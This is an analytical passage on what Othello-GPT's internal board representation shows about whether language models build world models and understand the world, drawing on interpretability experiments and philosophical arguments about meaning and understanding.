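The main example in the 2025 paper is a transformer trained on planetary orbits, which predicted positions very accurately but produced nonsensical laws of gravity when fine-tuned to predict forces. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply that the training set-up caused much of this failure. The original model divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which tokens were close together, and it never did this well.

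Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the inputs during training. A model given 100 past positions encoded the parameters of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, while one given only two encoded the force instead, with an *R*² of about 0.999. Both models predicted orbits, so what a network represents can depend on how many past positions it is given.

They did not test Othello, and their remedy does not apply to it. Two successive positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, but the last two moves in Othello leave most of the board unknown, so Othello-GPT needs the whole list of moves.

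### A readable board and a coarser generalization

The near-perfect linear-probe accuracy and the weak inductive-bias scores measure different things. Probes learn from many thousands of positions labelled square by square, while fine-tuning uses only 100 labels, without labels for individual squares. The residual stream also holds the latest move, the discs it flipped and signals about which moves are legal, and fine-tuning can use any of these. Two move lists that lead to the same board can differ in the latest move and the discs it flipped, so the model may label them differently even if its encoding of the board is identical.

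A readable board alone does not meet the standard in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, which quotes one of the researchers as saying that a system would need to "have a world model to adapt to any possible task".

The full-size Othello-GPT probably neglects useless squares only slightly. Its best linear probes misclassify only 0.4% of squares, so most useless squares would be readable even if every error fell on one. Rofin and colleagues found the gap in a smaller model, which they say encodes the board less accurately.

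Editing experiments have so far tested mainly the useful squares, because changing a useless one should not affect the next prediction. A delayed test could cover the useless squares. After the moves C5, C6, C7, researchers could change C7 to white in the activations at the third move, then add White's C4 and check whether the model predicts Black's moves as if C5 and C6 had flipped. Rofin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the language model Gemma 2, removing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on the next prediction and on later ones. In Othello, a delayed effect would show that the model's later predictions use a square's encoding from a point in the game where it did not help predict the next move.

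## Othello-GPT in the debate over whether language models understand

People often cite Othello-GPT as evidence that large language models understand the world. The argument runs as follows:

1. A network trained only to predict the next token in a sequence forms an internal state that matches the process behind the sequence.
2. It uses that state to make its predictions.
3. Next-token training therefore does not confine a network to surface statistics.
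4. Large language models, which also learn by predicting the next token, may therefore model the world that their training text describes.
5. If they do, they understand that world to some extent.

Experiments on the synthetic model support the first two claims well. Linear probes can decode nearly the whole board, and editing the model's representation of the board changes the predicted moves as the rules require, even for positions that no game can reach. The claim about next-token training also follows if it is only about what is possible, because a single counterexample refutes the claim that such training never produces this result.

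The moves determine the board, so a critic could call the board itself a statistic of the move list, but it is hardly a surface statistic. The edits rule out a network that predicts the next move from earlier ones with no intermediate record of the position. They also rule out anything like Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies in an enormous table, because such a table contains no board to edit.

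The last two claims go beyond the experiments. Extending the result to language models relies on analogy, and whether modelling the world amounts to understanding it depends on what "understanding" means.

In a 2023 letter quoted by Gupta and Pruthi (2025) in *Beyond World Models*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng called the Othello work a compelling demonstration that language models build world models, and concluded that they understand the world "to some extent". He added that there is no agreed scientific test for real understanding. In his essay about the crow, Kenneth Li explicitly declined to infer understanding, as Wu (2026) points out in *Map Users and Mapmakers*. Nanda took the result as proof that world models can emerge from next-token training, but as little evidence of whether they do in practice.

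Keyon Vafa, whose papers tested whether Othello models represent a coherent board, says in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that people naturally assume a system that speaks like a person must have a mental model like a person's. The Othello argument avoids this assumption because it is based on the network's activations rather than on how impressive its output looks. Extending the argument to language models without looking inside them would rely on the same assumption again.

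### Form and meaning

In 2020, before Othello-GPT existed, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey with it, which usually concerns something outside language. In their best-known example, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the two people stranded there. It can keep up small talk. But when one of them is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

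Othello-GPT is in much the same position as the octopus, since it receives only the messages. It still recovers the hidden board, so form can reveal more about the situation behind it than the example might suggest. But the training data cannot determine which squares the tokens refer to, because the game is symmetric. Reflecting the board across the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps C5 with E3, leaves the starting position unchanged, and turns every legal game into another that is equally likely in random play. The data are therefore equally consistent with the token for C5 referring to E3, and probes trained on reflected boards would work just as well. The link between tokens and squares comes from the researchers' table of tokens.

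This hardly matters for Othello, because the reflected game is still Othello. It matters more for language, where "bear" has to refer to bears, not just occupy the right place among other words. Bender and Koller could therefore accept every result on Othello-GPT and keep their main claim. The results contradict only the stronger view that training on form yields only patterns in word use.

The Harvard article recalls a related example by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a picture of Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has depicted him. The ant's picture is an accident, whereas the board in Othello-GPT's activations tracks the game from move to move and guides the model's predictions. The activations represent the position if reliable and useful correspondence is enough for representation, but they may not if representation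 also requires some contact with the thing represented.

### Which kind of understanding

The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds:

- **Conceptual understanding** is having one internal feature for the many ways in which a thing can appear, such as the different names and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.
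- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects such features into facts, and sometimes keeps the facts up to date.
- **Principled understanding** replaces many separate facts with a compact rule that connects them.

They credit Othello-GPT with state-of-the-world understanding, specifically the kind that tracks changes. They also consider a sceptical comparison with climate models. An expert can find jet streams in the output of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would say the model understands them. Similarly, a board state that only a nonlinear probe can find might not show that Othello-GPT understands the board.

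Beckmann and Queloz reply that linear probes can recover the board state from the network's activations, that the probe directions form a board-like grid, and that editing the activations changes the network's predictions. The editing result is the strongest of these replies and the grid is the weakest, since some of the grid appears even without the network's activations.

They also suggest that the network grasps the board as a connected system, because many squares affect each prediction in the championship model's saliency maps. That inference is doubtful because the maps rely on less accurate probes, which may have blurred them.

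A network trained on addition modulo 113, in which sums start again from zero on reaching 113, would be a clear case of principled understanding. It can first memorize its training examples and later learn a procedure that works for all pairs of numbers. Nobody has found a comparably compact procedure in Othello-GPT, which may instead rely on a bag of heuristics.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a more explicit definition. A system understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions:

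- It contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
- The model tracks the property systematically, without memorizing it.
- Fixed "bridge principles" connect the terms of the model to the target.
- The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

By design, the definition does not require consciousness or human psychology. Freeborn argues that Othello-GPT meets all four conditions and therefore understands the game and the state of the board.

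This seems right for the legal moves but goes too far for the board. The last condition requires the system to output claims about the property, and Freeborn explicitly excludes information that only a researcher's probe can extract. Othello-GPT outputs only moves. By this definition, it understands which moves are legal, and the board is the internal model it uses to derive them. One could treat its predictions as an indirect description of the board, but different boards can allow the same moves, as the boards after C5, C6, E3 and after C5, C6, F4 do.

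The bridge principles also deal with the reflected board, but only by definition. Freeborn counts fixed conventions, such as the table of tokens, as part of the system, so the token for C5 names C5. Bender and Koller could reply that the meaning then comes from the table, which people wrote.

### How compact the model is

For Freeborn, understanding comes in degrees, from a lookup table at one end to a compact model that works in many conditions at the other. One way to measure compactness is the minimum description length. A hypothesis *H* compresses the data *D* if stating the hypothesis, and then the data with its help, takes less space than listing the data:

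$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D)$$

A rough calculation shows where Othello-GPT falls. Listing 60 different squares in any order takes log₂(60!) bits, or about 34 bytes per game. If the network gives each actual move a log-probability of about −2, as in the position Nanda examined, its predictions reduce this to about 22 bytes. Its 25 million weights take 100 megabytes at four bytes each. For 20 million full-length games, the totals are as follows.

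| Description | Hypothesis (MB) | Games (MB) | Total (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of moves | 0 | 680 | 680 |
| Othello-GPT | 100 | 433 | 533 |
| Short program with the rules | under 0.1 | 433 | 433 |

Othello-GPT compresses its training games, so by this measure it is more than a lookup table. But its weights take up over a thousand times as much space as a short program would. The championship model does not compress its games, because a plain list of all 112,000 would take up only about 4 megabytes, less than its weights do. Four bytes per weight is more than networks usually need, but rounding the weights could not eliminate so large a difference.

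The calculation also bears on Melanie Mitchell's doubts. Her *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* asks whether language models have mostly memorized their data, learned many brittle shortcuts, or formed robust world models like those people seem to use. She describes world models as "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", which should also capture causes and yield predictions.

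Othello-GPT does well on most of this. When a hypothetical move is added to the list, it computes the resulting board, and if that board is edited, its predictions change to match. It falls short on compression because, although it has compressed the games, its version of the rules is enormous.

Freeborn reaches a similar conclusion about deep learning in general. Under the "fractured understanding hypothesis", networks often track real regularities, but in unnatural variables and with little to unify them. Freeborn gives the mine/theirs encoding as a mild example of unnatural variables, but this is a poor example because the rules for legal moves use the same distinction.

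The lack of unity fits Othello-GPT better. Freeborn borrows the term "monstrous" for a theory whose parts are so disconnected that evidence for one lends no support to the others. Othello-GPT has separate neurons for separate brackets, so learning that a bracket makes C1 legal may not help it recognize a similar bracket for F6.

Researchers could test this by removing every game in which one bracket becomes available from the training data, then checking whether the trained network recognizes that bracket. Removing only the games in which a player uses the bracket would not work, because the network would learn from the remaining games that nobody plays there. The earlier test without the opening C5 does not answer the question, since games with the other openings almost certainly included examples of every bracket.

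### Using a map and making one

Ng's conclusion also leaves open what a system that understands the world should be able to do. Wu approaches this question by distinguishing between using a map and making one. In Wu's example, two systems have the same map of six places and the same method for finding routes, so no test on that map can tell them apart. Both then receive complete reports about the connections in a new environment. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other can only keep using the old one.

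Wu grants that Othello-GPT has acquired a board representation and uses it to make predictions. But training produced that representation, and the finished network no longer includes the training procedure. Wu's framework separates five achievements, which apply to the finished network like this:

| Achievement | Evidence in Othello-GPT |
|---|---|
| Tracking a state across different inputs | Strong, from probes on unfamiliar games |
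| Applying a learned structure to new cases | Strong, from held-out games and edited boards |
| Learning a new structure from a full description | None, since its tokens cannot express a rule |
| Learning a new structure from examples | None without further training |
| Keeping what it has learned for later use | None beyond the current game, since its weights stay fixed |

The networks trained on two games in *MetaOthello* come closest to learning from examples, because they identify from the moves which game is being played. But they learned both sets of rules in training, and identifying which set applies is different from inferring the rules of a third game from a few examples.

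Language models have an advantage here, because a user can explain a new game in the prompt. Wu would count success at that game as learning from a description, which is a real achievement but does not show that the model could have worked out the rules from examples. Ng's claim is consistent with this analysis if "understand" means having and using a model of the world, but it needs more evidence if the word also implies an ability to learn about new worlds.

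### Tracking what happens and knowing why

Gupta and Pruthi question whether even a perfect world model would be enough for understanding. They object to treating a record of objects, states and transitions as understanding, but they do not deny that AI systems can understand.

They borrow their main example from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Suppose the input is 641, and someone asks why a certain domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can be used to trace the cause back through neighbouring dominoes that also never fell. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, but a record of which dominoes fell does not contain that fact.

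A disc in a corner of an Othello board never flips, because a disc flips only if it lies between two others, and no line continues past a corner. A network that tracks the board could get this right in every game, one position at a time, so correct predictions do not show that it represents why corner discs never flip.

Gupta and Pruthi make the same point about proofs and scientific theories. They follow the mathematician Henri Poincaré in distinguishing between checking each step of a proof and seeing why the steps come in that order. They also follow Karl Popper in arguing that understanding Niels Bohr's theory of the atom requires knowing that it was meant to explain the sharp lines in the light that atoms emit, and that being able to picture electrons jumping between orbits is not enough.

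One could object that a world model can include more abstract states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi reply that this makes the idea impossible to refute, since one could always add whatever state was missing. This is a fair criticism of the general idea, but particular claims can still be tested. Someone who thinks a network represents primality can train a probe for it, edit the representation the probe finds, and discover that the output does not change, which would count against the claim. Gupta and Pruthi's reply is stronger against the assumption that encoding a fact is the same as understanding what it explains.

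None of this conflicts with the Othello results, or even with Ng's qualified wording, but it limits what "understand" can mean when those results are the only evidence. They show that a network can track a situation and apply rules to it, which is much less than explaining why the rules have the consequences they do.

### From Othello to language

The analogy with language models has several weak points. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible contents each, and the list of moves determines the position exactly. Text leaves out most of the world, and it includes mistakes, lies and fiction. A language model may have to represent many possible situations at once, as well as who believes what.

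The rules of Othello also tie the text unusually closely to the world. Freeborn separates the question of whether language models understand human language from the question of whether this gives them an understanding of the world. For Othello-GPT the two questions are almost the same, because the "grammar" of a move list is the rules of the game. An English sentence, by contrast, can be grammatical and still false, so a model could learn a lot about English without tracking the facts.

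The synthetic model was also trained on 20 million games that covered the legal moves evenly. Ordinary text is more like the championship games, because people write for a purpose and leave out what seems obvious. Language models train on far more data than any Othello model, but that data must cover far more situations.

Other differences favour language models, so Othello is not simply the easier case. Othello-GPT receives only move tokens, while a language model can read rule books, descriptions of positions and programs that play the game. A language model can also write down intermediate results, which Othello-GPT cannot do.

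The differences do not affect the claim that next-token training can produce a world model, but they weaken the inference that it has done so in any particular language model. That inference needs evidence from the model in question. *From Tokens to States* (2026) calls Othello-GPT the cleanest demonstration of an internal world model and argues that the same structure appears in large models. As evidence, it cites work showing that Llama-2 encodes places and dates linearly. But a city's location does not change during a text, so this encoding is closer to a store of facts than to a board that changes with every move. The fact that locations can be read from the activations also does not show that the model uses them.

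Researchers found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older language model, and there is some evidence that the model uses it. When they raised the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Wu cautions that such a strong edit does not by itself show everything the feature does in normal operation. In Othello, by contrast, the rules determine exactly what an edit should change, so researchers can check every predicted move.

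Sceptics can also infer too much from a model's mistakes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined a network that Vafa and colleagues had trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. The routes it generated implied an incoherent street map. But they could identify 99.6% of intersections from the network's internal state with at least 90% accuracy, and when they changed the encoded position, the next turn changed to suit the new location. Most illegal turns occurred when the signal for the current position weakened and other intersections interfered with it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

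Some failures do reflect a poor map. In networks trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes, the same method reached 90% accuracy for only 13% to 17% of intersections. The championship model seems closer to this case, because probes also recover its board state less accurately. Researchers have to look inside the network to tell the two kinds of failure apart.

The taxi network's directions for different intersections also overlap, a problem that Othello-GPT largely avoids. Othello-GPT has 512 dimensions for the 128 directions that encode its board, while the taxi network represents 4,516 intersections, with most of the variation between them confined to 244 dimensions. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so the next turn is often legal even when the network confuses two intersections. A language model has to represent far more things than it has dimensions,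 so it could have an accurate model of the world and still lose track of the current state.
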